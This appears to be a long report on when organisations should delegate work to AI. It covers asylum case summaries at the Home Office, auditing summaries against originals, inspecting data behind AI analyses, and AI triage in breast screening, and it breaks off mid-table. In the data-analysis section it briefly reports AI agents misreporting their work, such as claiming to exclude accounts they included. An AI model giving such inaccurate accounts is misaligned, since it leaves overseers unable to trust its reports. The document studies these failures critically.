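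Workers' freedom to leave does not always discourage firms from training them. Singh and colleagues show that firms that can't compete on pay may attract people by offering jobs that build skill. But these firms have the most reason to invest in workers who are already nearly as good as the AI. A firm whose staff cannot leave would invest most in the least skilled, because it wants only a competent fallback and those workers have the most to learn. Competition for staff may therefore do little to improve training for beginners.

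A firm can also rely on other employers to train experts. Lovett (2026) points out in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* that a firm that cuts a junior post keeps the whole saving, while every employer in the profession shares the loss of a future expert. Lovett presents this as a prediction and doesn't claim that any profession has yet run short of experts because of AI.

Hiring figures are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. However, Catrinescu notes that the European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area mostly to the economic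 cycle. Firms might also be hiring fewer juniors because they expect to need fewer experts, which would not be underinvestment.

The loss of expertise may take years to show. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* points out that the people who now get the most from AI learned their skills before it arrived. The first supervisors of the automated plants Bainbridge described had also learned theirs before automation. Until today's experienced staff retire, a firm that has stopped training juniors can look as capable as one that hasn't.

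### When to let a skill go

Keeping a skill can cost more than it is worth. Suppose the benefits office could pass its applications to a neighbouring agency whenever its AI failed. Being ready for a failure would then be worth nothing, and the practice would be worth €15,000 a year but cost €20,000. If the AI also improved until staff caught hardly any errors, there would be almost no reason to continue the practice.

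In Caosun and Aral's model, when AI helps novices and experts equally, full automation raises long-run output if an unskilled worker with AI produces more than a fully skilled worker alone. This holds even though the worker's skill falls to zero. Collins's point about the recruiters strengthens the case for full automation, because a person who wrongly overrules a good tool adds errors as well as cost.

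Experience with calculators also gives some reason not to worry. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. This shows that a tool need not erode a skill, but not that people can safely do without the skill. Margondai and colleagues also point out that calculators left the reasoning to the pupil, whereas generative AI can do the reasoning too.

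A skill is much safer to give up if people don't need it to judge the machine's work. Few office workers now learn shorthand, for example, but they don't need it to tell whether a recording of a meeting is audible. Someone who has never read case files closely, however, may be unable to tell that a summary of one is wrong.

A skill is also easier to give up than to get back. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population in which people copy their more successful peers and lose skill when they rely on AI. A temporary drop in the price of AI can leave the population dependent on it even after the price returns to its old level. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that an organisation should consider what it would pay for a tool once it had no alternative. If the decision is close, keeping some practice for another year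 is safer, because the organisation can still drop it later.

### Questions for sorting tasks

Few organisations could estimate every number in the rule for every task, but simpler questions are enough to sort most tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists features that matter when handing over work, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can verify the result and whether anyone can undo it.

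Whether to hand over a task depends partly on whether anyone can see the errors later. If AI copies invoices into a ledger, many mistakes will be discovered when the accounts don't balance or a supplier complains. If it wrongly clears a fraudulent benefit application, there may be no complaint. An organisation that cannot see such errors doesn't know how much harm they do, so it should have people examine a random sample of cases before it decides to give up the skill.

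Whether to hand over a task depends partly on whether there is an independent backup. A second AI product is a poor backup if it runs on the same underlying model, since it may go down at the same time and make the same mistakes. Contractors or another agency can help only if their own staff are still in practice. Hiring experts in an emergency may not work because, as Lovett notes, recruitment moves expertise between employers but cannot produce more of it on demand.

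Handing over a task can do more harm if the task trains people for harder ones. Beger, Korchi and Agten warn in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) that trainees who read fewer routine scans may not develop the same judgement. In one of the futures they describe, AI handles the routine scans and radiologists get the ambiguous, rare and high-stakes ones. Copying invoices probably teaches much less, so an organisation loses little by handing it over completely.

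The right tasks to hand over can differ between two people who do the same job. An experienced benefits officer might reasonably leave most routine applications to AI, while a trainee in the same office should still read many of them in full, because the trainee has not yet learned what an ordinary application looks like.

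## Reading case files through AI summaries

Experienced officers also have reason to read files in full, because a summary can leave out the detail on which a case depends. This matters particularly in asylum claims, where the officer often has little to go on except what the claimant said in an interview.

### What a reader of the original gets

In September 2026 a British tribunal heard appeals by two Kurdish brothers from Turkey. They said the authorities had detained them twice and accused them of supporting the PKK, a Kurdish group that Britain lists as a terrorist organisation. According to Solicitors Journal's *MU & Anor v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry) accepted much of the background, so the outcome depended on whether the judge believed the brothers. In their first interviews, both had answered "no" when asked about detentions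 and accusations. Their later accounts conflicted on dates and on whether they had been detained together, and a beating came up only under questioning. The judge dismissed both appeals.

An accurate summary of the later interviews might have included the two detentions the brothers reported and their fear of arrest, but it would have left out almost everything that persuaded the judge. Reading the original can also help a claimant. An apparent contradiction may come from an interpreter's mistake or a badly worded question, but the officer has to read the exchange to find out.

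The legal scholar Johari points out that trauma often fragments asylum testimony, while generative models write coherent prose whether or not their source was coherent. A halting account and a fluent one could therefore produce similar summaries. This might occasionally protect a claimant from an officer who mistakes hesitation for lying, but it also hides the places where a careful reader would want to ask another question.

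It is especially hard to tell from a summary what the original file doesn't mention. Summaries omit details, so if one does not include an arrest, the reader can't know whether the claimant never mentioned one or the summary dropped it.

People leave things out too. Solicitors Journal's *AM and another v Secretary of State for the Home Department* describes a 2026 case in which the Court of Appeal allowed an appeal partly because a tribunal judge had not properly addressed the evidence of the claimant's husband. The appeal judges could see this by comparing the ruling with the evidence. However, judges may not always reread the file on appeal. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges now have approval to use Microsoft's Copilot to summarise bundles of evidence.

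### Errors that a reader can't see

Suppose a claimant tells an interviewer: "Soldiers held me for two nights, I think in March. They didn't hurt me. They took my neighbour the same night and he never came back." A summary of this invented testimony could go wrong in several ways:

| Fault | What the summary contains | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "Soldiers beat the claimant." | The claimant said the opposite |
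| Omission | "Soldiers held the claimant for two nights, possibly in March, without hurting her." | The neighbour has disappeared from the account |
| Lost qualification | "Soldiers held the claimant for two nights in March." | She wasn't sure of the month |
| Changed emphasis | "The claimant came to no harm in a short detention, possibly in March. A neighbour did not return." | Each statement is true, but the danger sounds smaller |

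Leaving even a small qualification out of a summary can damage a claimant's credibility. If the summary omits that the claimant was unsure of the month, and the claimant later gives it as April, an officer who remembers the summary may see a contradiction.

Readers can sometimes catch a fabrication without the original file by checking it against other sources. Human Trafficking Search's *UK Home Office used “AI-hallucinated” evidence to deny asylum* describes how the Home Office cited a nonexistent government policy document when it refused a Moroccan woman's claim. Anyone could have searched for the document, but a tribunal judge relied on it when rejecting her first appeal.

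Readers can notice the other faults only if they have the transcript or know in some other way what the claimant said. The summary doesn't show where something was left out, and a date the claimant qualified with "I think" looks like any other date once the summary omits those words. A summary with the wrong emphasis may still consist entirely of true sentences.

### The Home Office pilot

The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the officials who decide asylum claims. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (Home Office, 2025) describes two eight-week trials of the tool in 2024. Staff who had the tool logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without it logged 95. Those with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. Checks on a sample of decisions found similar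 quality in both groups.

The finding on quality is weaker than it looks because specialists checked all the summaries before the caseworkers received any, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information. The pilot therefore shows how people decide when using checked summaries, which is much safer than using unchecked ones.

In a survey after the first trial, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 people replied, so this was probably six people. Most respondents (77%) thought the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* reported this last result as less than half of caseworkers saying that the tool gave them the "correct information". That is a much more serious complaint, and readers of the article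 could not tell that the meaning had changed.

No caseworker in the follow-up interviews felt that a summary had influenced a decision. This is somewhat reassuring, but a caseworker who missed a fact because the summary left it out would have no reason to suspect the omission.

Some users saw little time saving because the summaries had no references to the transcript. The designers had left these out to keep the pilot technically simple. References would make it quicker to check what a summary contains, but wouldn't help readers find omissions.

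### The rollout and the legal challenge

The Home Office began using the tool in April 2026. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, found that the tool runs on GPT-4o and that the Home Office doesn't tell claimants when AI has summarised their case.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion published in March, argues that officers may rely on summaries at the expense of the original evidence. This could make a decision unlawful, because the law requires officers to consider all the material facts. The opinion also points out that officers can't trace a statement in the summary back to the transcript, and that claimants can't correct a summary they never see. It is a legal argument that a campaign group paid for, and has less authority than a court ruling,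 but its practical objections don't depend on how a court would interpret the law.

In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament on 28 April, the Home Office minister Alex Norris defended the government's use of the tool. He said officers can't use it to decide a claim and must read all the evidence and case notes before making a decision. He added that routine quality checks include a question about whether officers considered every document.

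In June, Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* objected that officers don't have to verify the AI's output against the source. This can be true even if officers read the whole transcript, because they can do so without comparing it with the summary. They may then write the decision with the summary open because it is shorter.

### Does the time saved fit with reading everything?

If the 23 minutes saved is 32% of the usual time, officers took about 72 minutes to review a transcript without the tool and about 49 with it. At first sight this is hard to reconcile with the minister's answer, because someone who reads the whole transcript and a summary has more to read than someone who reads the transcript alone.

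*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) argues that the tool saves time only insofar as the summary replaces the record. This slightly overstates the case. An officer could read 50 pages in 49 minutes, about a page a minute. Officers may also return to a file several times, and the pilot's users described the summary as a refresher. An officer who conducted the interview and read the transcript once could reasonably use a summary to remember it before writing the decision.

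Many asylum decision makers interview the claimants whose cases they decide. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, surveyed decision makers in July 2025, and 73% said they always or often worked this way, under a model called "interview-decide". However, 42% of decision makers left in the year or so to May 2025, typically after about 11 months in the job, so some cases are likely to pass to an officer who never met the claimant.

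Officers also have a strong incentive to skim. In the same survey, 84% believed that senior managers put the quantity of decisions first, and 2% believed they put quality first. More than half of interviews ran over the two hours allotted. A rule that staff must read everything is weak protection if they can't meet their targets while following it.

The requirement and the saving are compatible if the tool mostly replaces second and third readings. If it saves 23 minutes on the first reading, officers are probably reading less, or reading less carefully. The Home Office could find out which is happening by timing first and later readings separately, then asking officers about details that appear in the transcript but not in the summary. The pilot relied on times that staff logged themselves, so it can't settle the question.

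Any time saved has not made decisions faster overall. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that monthly initial decisions since April were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staffing and changes in policy could explain this, so it isn't evidence that the tool slows people down.

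### What "failed" meant

According to Illingworth's newsletter, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries after the rollout, of which 45 (22%) failed and 139 passed. Summaries that failed or that a checker flagged went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed.

These numbers come from the Home Office's replies to freedom of information requests. The Open Rights Group's report called the test for failure unclear, but Illingworth quotes a reply from September that defines it. A summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. The form also includes a relevance score, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score doesn't count as a failure.

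This makes the 22% hard to interpret. A summary could leave out the fact on which a claim depends and still pass, if the rest was accurate and the specialist found it useful. Another could fail because it was confusing, even if it would not have changed any officer's decision. The Open Rights Group compares the 22%, and the 15% that failed the second review, with the 9% that specialists removed during the pilot. But missing information was one reason for removal in the pilot, so the figures measure different things and can't show whether the tool got worse.

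The Open Rights Group also criticises the Home Office for checking only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 summaries between April and July. But if the specialists randomly chose the 203 summaries they checked, the sample is large enough to put the failure rate between about 17% and 28%, and this range would be almost the same for a total of 7,000 summaries or 7 million. A non-random sample or a test that misses omissions would be a bigger problem than the small share.

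Officers' own reports are a poor substitute for these checks. Illingworth found that the inbox for reporting bad summaries had received seven reports in four months. Even if only 15% of the estimated 70,000 summaries were faulty, that would be more than 10,000. Most officers who received a faulty summary apparently didn't notice the faults or didn't report them.

None of this shows that officers decided better before they had the tool. The Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* cites a National Audit Office finding that 42% of sampled decisions in the year to May 2025, before the tool was in general use, had "significant or fail errors". An AI summary might help a poorly trained officer who would otherwise lose track of a long transcript. To find out, the Home Office would have to compare decisions made with unscreened summaries to decisions made without summaries.

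### What experiments on summaries add

AI summaries of scientific research often omit qualifications. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original texts. The models often turned a finding about the people in a study into a general claim, for example by changing "the treatment was effective" to "the treatment is effective". Their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such broad generalisations. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made these generalisations more likely.

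One of the models was GPT-4o, which the Home Office tool uses. A scientific article is very different from an asylum interview, so the error rates don't carry over. But the tendency to replace a limited statement with a broader one would matter in both.

Bainbridge's suspicion that people learn less from information they take in without effort has some experimental support. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Melumad and Yun report seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. People learned about an everyday topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either an AI answer or web links, then wrote advice for somebody else. Those who used AI felt they had learned less deeply, and their advice was sparser and less original, even when both groups had the same core facts.

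People who used web links had to compare sources and combine the information themselves, much as caseworkers do when they write their own summaries. Open Rights Group argues in *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* that writing a summary helps an officer order their thoughts before deciding. Melumad and Yun didn't test professionals or case files, so extending their result to caseworkers is only plausible. An officer who reads the transcript closely as well as the AI summary may lose very little.

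Newer models invent less but may still leave things out. In a small, informal test in October 2026, Illingworth asked four chatbots health questions and found that the errors had gone but the omissions remained. Omission is probably harder to fix than invention, because the importance of a detail can depend on another document or on a question nobody has asked yet.

### Checking summaries against the originals

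An organisation can find these errors by having people regularly reread originals:

1. Draw files at random from everything the tool has summarised. Don't let staff choose them, and don't limit the draw to files that somebody has complained about.
2. Have an experienced person read the original before seeing the summary or the decision. They should write down the main facts, any contradictions or doubts, anything they expected to find but didn't, and the decision they would make.
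3. Compare these notes with the summary and record every invention, omission, lost qualification and change of emphasis.
4. Mark the differences that could change the decision. Ask a second person to judge the doubtful ones.
5. Correct the affected cases, and start a new count whenever the model or its instructions change.

Reading the summary first influences what people look for in the transcript. They will tend to check that the summary's statements appear there, which catches invented statements but can easily miss what the summary left out.

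The Home Office already has a suitable definition for the fourth step. In the description Tuckett reproduces, a critical error is one that affects a decision so much that the outcome "cannot necessarily be relied upon". A summary with such an error should fail even if everything else in it is correct.

If a checker rereads 100 files and finds no serious error, some of the other summaries may still contain one. When the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in 100 files is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 37% for a rate of 1% and just under 5% for a rate of 3%. The organisation can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below about 3%, but it can't claim that the rate is zero or even below 1%. Among 70,000 cases, a rate of 3% would mean 2,100 people whose summaries had a serious error.

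A quick way to get this limit is to divide 3 by the number of files. The last column below uses the 72 minutes that officers in the pilot apparently took to review a transcript without AI:

| Files reread with no serious error | The rate is probably below | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 36 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 120 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 360 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1,200 |

Comparing the notes with the summaries would take a large organisation little time relative to what the summaries save. Saving 23 minutes on each of 70,000 cases would free nearly 27,000 hours, and reading 1,000 originals would use less than 5% of that time. A small office with a few hundred cases a year can't get such a precise answer from the comparison, and may be better off reading all its originals when the decisions are serious.

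If the checker finds one serious error in 100 files, the true rate could be almost 5%. The limits also assume that the checker notices every serious error. If the checker catches only 80% of them, finding none in 100 files means only that the rate is probably below about 3.7%.

An average can also hide a group for whom the tool works badly. If only 10 of the 100 files involve interviews through an interpreter, and none of the 10 has an error, the error rate for those interviews could still be as high as 26%. The organisation should draw extra files from groups like this and report their results separately. When it calculates the overall rate, it should weight each group by its share of the caseload so that the extra files don't distort the result.

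## Inspecting data when AI does the analysis

A checker can compare a summary of an interview with the transcript, but an average combines hundreds or thousands of records, so there is no single original to compare it with. Someone has to look at the records to find out whether they make sense, and analysts used to do this while preparing the data. When AI prepares and analyses the data, nobody may look at them.

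### What people learn from rows and plots

An analyst who scrolls through a table and plots each column before computing anything can notice impossible values, such as a parcel that arrived before it left. The analyst can also easily see gaps, duplicate rows and sudden jumps where a site began recording weights in kilograms instead of pounds.

Oddities like these aren't always errors. *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization* (2026) points out that repeated rows may record events that happened twice, and that a missing value may mean the information was unavailable. It often takes someone who knows how the work is done to tell these cases from errors.

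The statistician Francis Anscombe showed in *Graphs in Statistical Analysis* (1973) how much summary figures can hide. He made up four datasets, each with 11 pairs of numbers, x and y. In all four, x averages 9, y averages 7.5, the correlation is about 0.82 and the best-fitting straight line is y = 3 + 0.5x. But the plots look completely different:

| Dataset | What a plot shows | Problem with the line |
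|---|---|---|
| 1 | Points scattered around a rising line | None |
| 2 | A smooth curve that rises and then starts to fall | It predicts that y keeps rising |
| 3 | Ten points almost exactly on a line and one far above it | One point makes it too steep |
| 4 | Ten points with the same x and one far to the right | Its slope depends entirely on one point |

Someone who received only the summary statistics couldn't tell which of the four datasets they came from. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't help, because it is correct for all four.

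### A broken scanner

Suppose a company makes 1,000 deliveries a month, which take three days on average. One month, delivery times don't change, but a broken scanner records 200 deliveries as taking zero days. If those 200 were typical, the recorded average is (800 × 3 + 200 × 0) ÷ 1,000, or 2.4 days. The AI system writes in the monthly report that the average delivery time has fallen by 20%.

The full distribution might look like this:

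| Days taken | Actual deliveries | Recorded deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | 250 | 200 |
| 3 | 300 | 240 |
| 4 | 250 | 200 |
| 5 | 100 | 80 |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.4 |

There are now 200 deliveries at zero days, where there used to be none, and fewer at every length from one to five days. The median is still three days. If deliveries had become faster, more of them would probably have taken one or two days. The new bar at zero would be obvious on a bar chart, and an analyst who opened those 200 rows might find that they all came from the same scanner.

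A manager who sees only the report cannot notice any of this. An average of 2.4 days is plausible, and the manager may think of a reason for it, such as a new delivery route. The fault could also hide a slowdown. If the other 800 deliveries had slowed to an average of 3.3 days, the recorded average would be 2.64, and the report would still show a 12% improvement.

The chart doesn't prove the zeros are wrong, since the company might have started same-day delivery. But after seeing it, the manager knows to ask about them, and anyone at the depot could answer.

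### Why people miss what is in front of them

People who look for one thing in data can easily miss another. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students invented data on the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took on one day. One group had to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and then say what else they could conclude. The other group only had to say what they concluded. Anyone who plotted steps against body mass index would see a picture of a waving gorilla.

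The odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high for students without a hypothesis as for students with one. Students who had hypotheses often didn't plot the data, because they could answer the questions without doing so. The estimate of 4.8 comes from only 33 students (p = 0.034), so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The instructions may also have mattered. As quoted in the blog post *Your AI can't see gorillas* (chi-raag, 2025), only the instructions for the group without hypotheses included "Examine the data appropriately!"

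Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, accept that a bad hypothesis can be a liability but dispute the case for "hypothesis-free" exploration. In their reply, Yanai and Lercher (2021) argue only that it often helps to explore a rich dataset with an open mind, whether instead of testing a hypothesis or alongside it. A manager can follow this advice without settling the dispute, by looking at the data before reading the AI's conclusions.

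People do not always notice what a plot shows. *Jurassic Mark* (2021) reports experiments in which people judged scatterplots that contained a drawing of a dinosaur. When the plots were visible for one second, 14 of 15 people missed the dinosaur, and at two and a half seconds, 11 of 18 missed it. Managers can look for longer, but someone who only checks whether a line goes up might miss something just as obvious.

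### Whether AI analysts notice

In February 2025, chi-raag gave the gorilla data to ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the open-ended instructions. Both models reported averages and described how steps related to body mass index, but neither mentioned the gorilla. When chi-raag uploaded the plot as an image, both models noticed an artificial pattern but still didn't recognise the gorilla. *OpenAI vs the gorilla dataset*, by koaning, describes a similar informal test in which OpenAI's data analyst drew the gorilla among its charts, then reported a highly significant difference between men and women.

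Newer models are much better at describing plots that contradict their expectations. Posit, which makes data-analysis software, tests this by secretly altering well-known datasets so that they show a trend a model would not expect. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch and Altman, 2026) reports that the best score rose from 9% in March 2025 to 73% in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored the 73%, and nearly all its failures occurred when a safety filter passed the question to another model.

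A harder test from Posit (2026) is closer to ordinary analysis. An AI agent does some routine work and then draws a plot with a subtle but realistic flaw, such as one caused by a stuck sensor or by filling in missing values with estimates. The agent gets a full point for mentioning the flaw unprompted and half a point for mentioning it only when the user asks what the plot shows. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash shared the best score, 16%.

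These models might still have caught the broken scanner, because Posit found that they usually mentioned slightly more pronounced flaws. Posit believes human data scientists would do better on the test but gives no human scores. More capable models have come out since July, and scores rose quickly on the earlier test, so the 16% may already be out of date.

The models sometimes added a fitted line to a plot without being asked, and were then much less likely to mention the flaw. Plots without such lines do seem to help AI. Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025), in *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, found that two earlier models described data more accurately when given a scatterplot as well as the numbers.

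AI does well when someone asks it directly what is wrong with the data. In *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) planted faults in tables of 1,000 rows, such as a category label that really meant "missing", and asked six leading models about them. The models answered 83.8% of the questions correctly. This isn't directly comparable with Posit's 16%, because the faults were different and the models could examine the tables with code. But it suggests that managers should ask about faults rather than wait for the AI to mention them.

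The models were worse at working out how one column affects another. They got 51% of these questions right when the question used statistical terms and 33% when it used business language. Giving them ready-made statistical summaries of the table raised these scores to 71% and 65%. A manager who asks "what is driving our costs?" may therefore get a less reliable answer than an analyst who names the method to use.

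### Errors that enter during the analysis

AI can also start with sound data and lose some of it during analysis. When an analyst combines two tables, the software often keeps only the rows that have a match in both. *Fail Loudly* (2026) gives an example of an AI agent losing a whole year of data this way, without any error message. Such mistakes persisted even in an agent that repeatedly checked its own work.

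An AI agent's explanation of its analysis may not reveal a mistake. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can say it excluded trial accounts when its calculation included them. The resulting figure looks normal, so a manager has little reason to ask for the calculation.

Asking the AI to check its answer does not reliably correct errors. In an informal test, KDnuggets' *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets* put ordinary business questions, such as the average delivery time, to GPT-5.6 Terra. The tester then told the model that the numbers were going to executives and asked it to verify everything. In one case it corrected a row count but approved a backwards conclusion, and in another it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

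A human analyst in between helps, but may mostly pass on the AI's choices. In an Anthropic experiment from October 2026, 50 experienced analysts used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to assess a fictional advice programme for farms. They had to make four choices between reasonable methods. One, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, was whether to measure output per hectare or per unit of cost. The researchers randomised which method each agent favoured.

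The analysts chose the AI agent's method 86% of the time, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. The researchers would expect about 50% if the agent had no influence. When the agent disagreed with a preference the analysts had already stated, they switched in 60% of cases. Later, 77% of them repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% said where the arguments came from.

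This doesn't show that the agent made their analysis worse. Both methods were reasonable each time, and the researchers had given the agents strong preferences. Three of the 50 analysts made serious errors, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without AI, although those 11 were less experienced on average. But a manager who asks an analyst for a second opinion on the AI's method may unknowingly get the AI's opinion again.

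*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study of 22 analysts in which some went back to the original data when they weren't sure how the AI had reached an intermediate result.

### Whether managers skip the raw data

The evidence about managers is much weaker. Most of it comes from surveys in which people describe their own habits and answer questions about trust or checking in general, not about whether anyone opened the data.

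In the best-known survey, by Lee and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, workers who trusted generative AI more were less inclined to think critically, according to Dir.bg's summary, *Ръководители все по-често прехвърлят вземането на решения на AI*. The workers reported their own critical thinking, and the survey can't show whether trust reduced it. People may also trust AI more on easy tasks that need less thought.

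In a survey of 5,002 US office workers who use AI, about 33% of executives said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16% of staff who weren't managers. The research company Charter ran the survey, which Peck (2026) reports in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*. Peck notes that the survey did not measure whether executives follow AI's advice when a decision matters.

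*Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that 81% of executives in the same survey said they always or usually fact-check AI output, compared with 71% of workers, but executives were also 3.3 times as likely to use output they doubted. Fact-checking may also not involve looking at the data. A manager could confirm every number in the delivery report against the company's database and still believe deliveries had become faster.

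British surveys suggest that lack of time and access is part of the problem. In ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI*, 62% of business leaders said there wasn't enough time to analyse data before a decision, and six in ten said data was too difficult to access at their level. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports that 56% had made a major decision based on an AI insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading. Only 29% said they verified AI output most of the time, and 36% checked it with another AI tool. Confluent and GWI, the firms behind these surveys, sell data products, so they have a commercial interest in the problem.

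There are also anecdotes of people ignoring evidence that was easy to reach. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, describe a medical prediction tool that also showed users the most similar patients. The people who helped build it liked this feature, but wider audiences didn't use it. The team also saw clinicians trust predictions that the team knew were wrong.

Experiments on managers are rarer, and they don't test whether managers look at raw data. In one from Boston University and the consultancy BCG, 813 managers in finance and human resources spent 20 minutes checking five documents that contained deliberate errors. The researchers labelled each document as the work of an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a person. According to HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, the label made no significant difference overall to how many errors managers found. The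 exception was managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, who found 17% fewer errors under the "AI employee" label than under the "AI tool" label. BCG's summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, gives a similar figure of 18% without mentioning that the effect was limited to these managers.

In another experiment, nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) found that those who consulted ChatGPT became overconfident and made worse forecasts, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and made better ones. But the experiment covered only one share price.

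People can also be more confident in answers than in their ability to check them. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months, with 21 to 36 people each time. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest mathematics problem to 47.8% on the hardest. The share who believed they had solved the hardest problem was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share who had, and fewer people thought they could prove their answer than thought it was correct. The study had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show that AI caused the overconfidence.

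### Why AI might improve inspection

Managers often didn't see raw data before AI either. The consultancy Deloitte points out that dashboards have multiplied while leaders rarely ask where the information comes from. The uncertainty absorption that March and Simon described is also much older than AI. A busy human analyst could easily have reported the 20% improvement too. The main difference is that the analyst would have handled the rows and might have remembered the zeros if asked about them.

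AI can also check far more data than people can. If five of the 1,000 delivery records are wrong, someone who reads 20 random rows has about a 90% chance of seeing none of them, whereas software can test every row. The AI agents in *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization* look for duplicates, placeholders, out-of-range values and inconsistencies between related fields. One agent reviews the findings before another changes the data.

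But checking every row helps only if the check can detect the fault. If the company allows same-day delivery, a test for out-of-range values will accept all 200 zeros. AI and human inspection therefore work best together, because the AI can search for rare faults and draw the charts in seconds, and somebody who knows the depot can judge whether the pattern is possible.

Some faults don't appear in the rows of a dataset. *The A.I. Risk Nobody Audits* (2026), an Observer article written by a research software vendor, points out that every number in a presentation can be correct while the recommendation is unsound, for example because the survey went to the wrong customers. To discover this, a manager has to ask how the data was collected.

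### A short inspection routine

A manager doesn't need to repeat the analysis to catch many of these faults. Before an important decision, the manager can:

1. Look at about 20 random rows before reading the conclusions, much as a checker rereads random case files. Add the rows with the highest and lowest values, and ask what one row represents and who is missing from the data.
2. Look at the full distribution of the main figure for this period and the last one, without averages or fitted lines. Unexpected peaks and gaps need an explanation.
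3. Plot the same figure by week and by site, which can reveal a change in how somebody recorded it.
4. Ask how many rows the AI started with and how many remained after each step. Find out why any disappeared.
5. Ask the AI directly about missing values, duplicates, placeholders and changes of unit, but treat its answers as leads to follow up.
6. Show anything odd to someone who collects the data or does the work it describes.

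The second step alone would have exposed the broken scanner. An analyst or an AI system can prepare the charts, so most of this may take the manager only a few minutes. For a monthly report, the whole routine is most useful when the report is new, when someone changes the software or how staff record the data, and when a figure moves unexpectedly. This includes unexpected improvements, which people have less reason to question.

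## Medical triage by AI

Many hospitals have too few radiologists to give every scan the same attention, so some use AI for triage, which lets doctors spend more of their time on the scans most likely to show disease. Much of the best evidence on AI triage comes from breast cancer screening, where more than 99% of scans show no cancer and researchers can find out later who became ill.

### Scores, thresholds and rules

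A triage system scores each case, then applies one rule to cases above a threshold and another to cases below it.

One possible rule is to read high-risk cases first. ICT&health's *AI triage tool reduces waiting times for breast cancer diagnosis* (2026) describes a Californian system that moves women with high-risk mammograms (breast X-rays) more quickly to further imaging and, if necessary, a biopsy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial at four stroke centres in which software that detected blocked arteries on scans and alerted staff cut the time to clot removal by about 11 minutes. Low-risk cases may wait longer under this rule, but a doctor still reads them all.

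Another rule is to have one doctor read low-risk cases instead of two. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. If the AI sorts well, very few of those extra cancers will be in the low-risk group, so a second reading there will find few of them. A hospital can also leave low-risk cases unread by doctors.

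Suppose 10,000 people attend screening and 60 of them have cancer (all these figures are illustrative). The AI puts 7,000 people in a low-risk group that contains 3 of the cancers. The other 3,000 people have the remaining 57. If two radiologists normally read every scan, the choice of rule makes a large difference:

| Rule for the low-risk group | Total readings | Saving | The 3 cancers in the low-risk group |
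|---|---|---|---|
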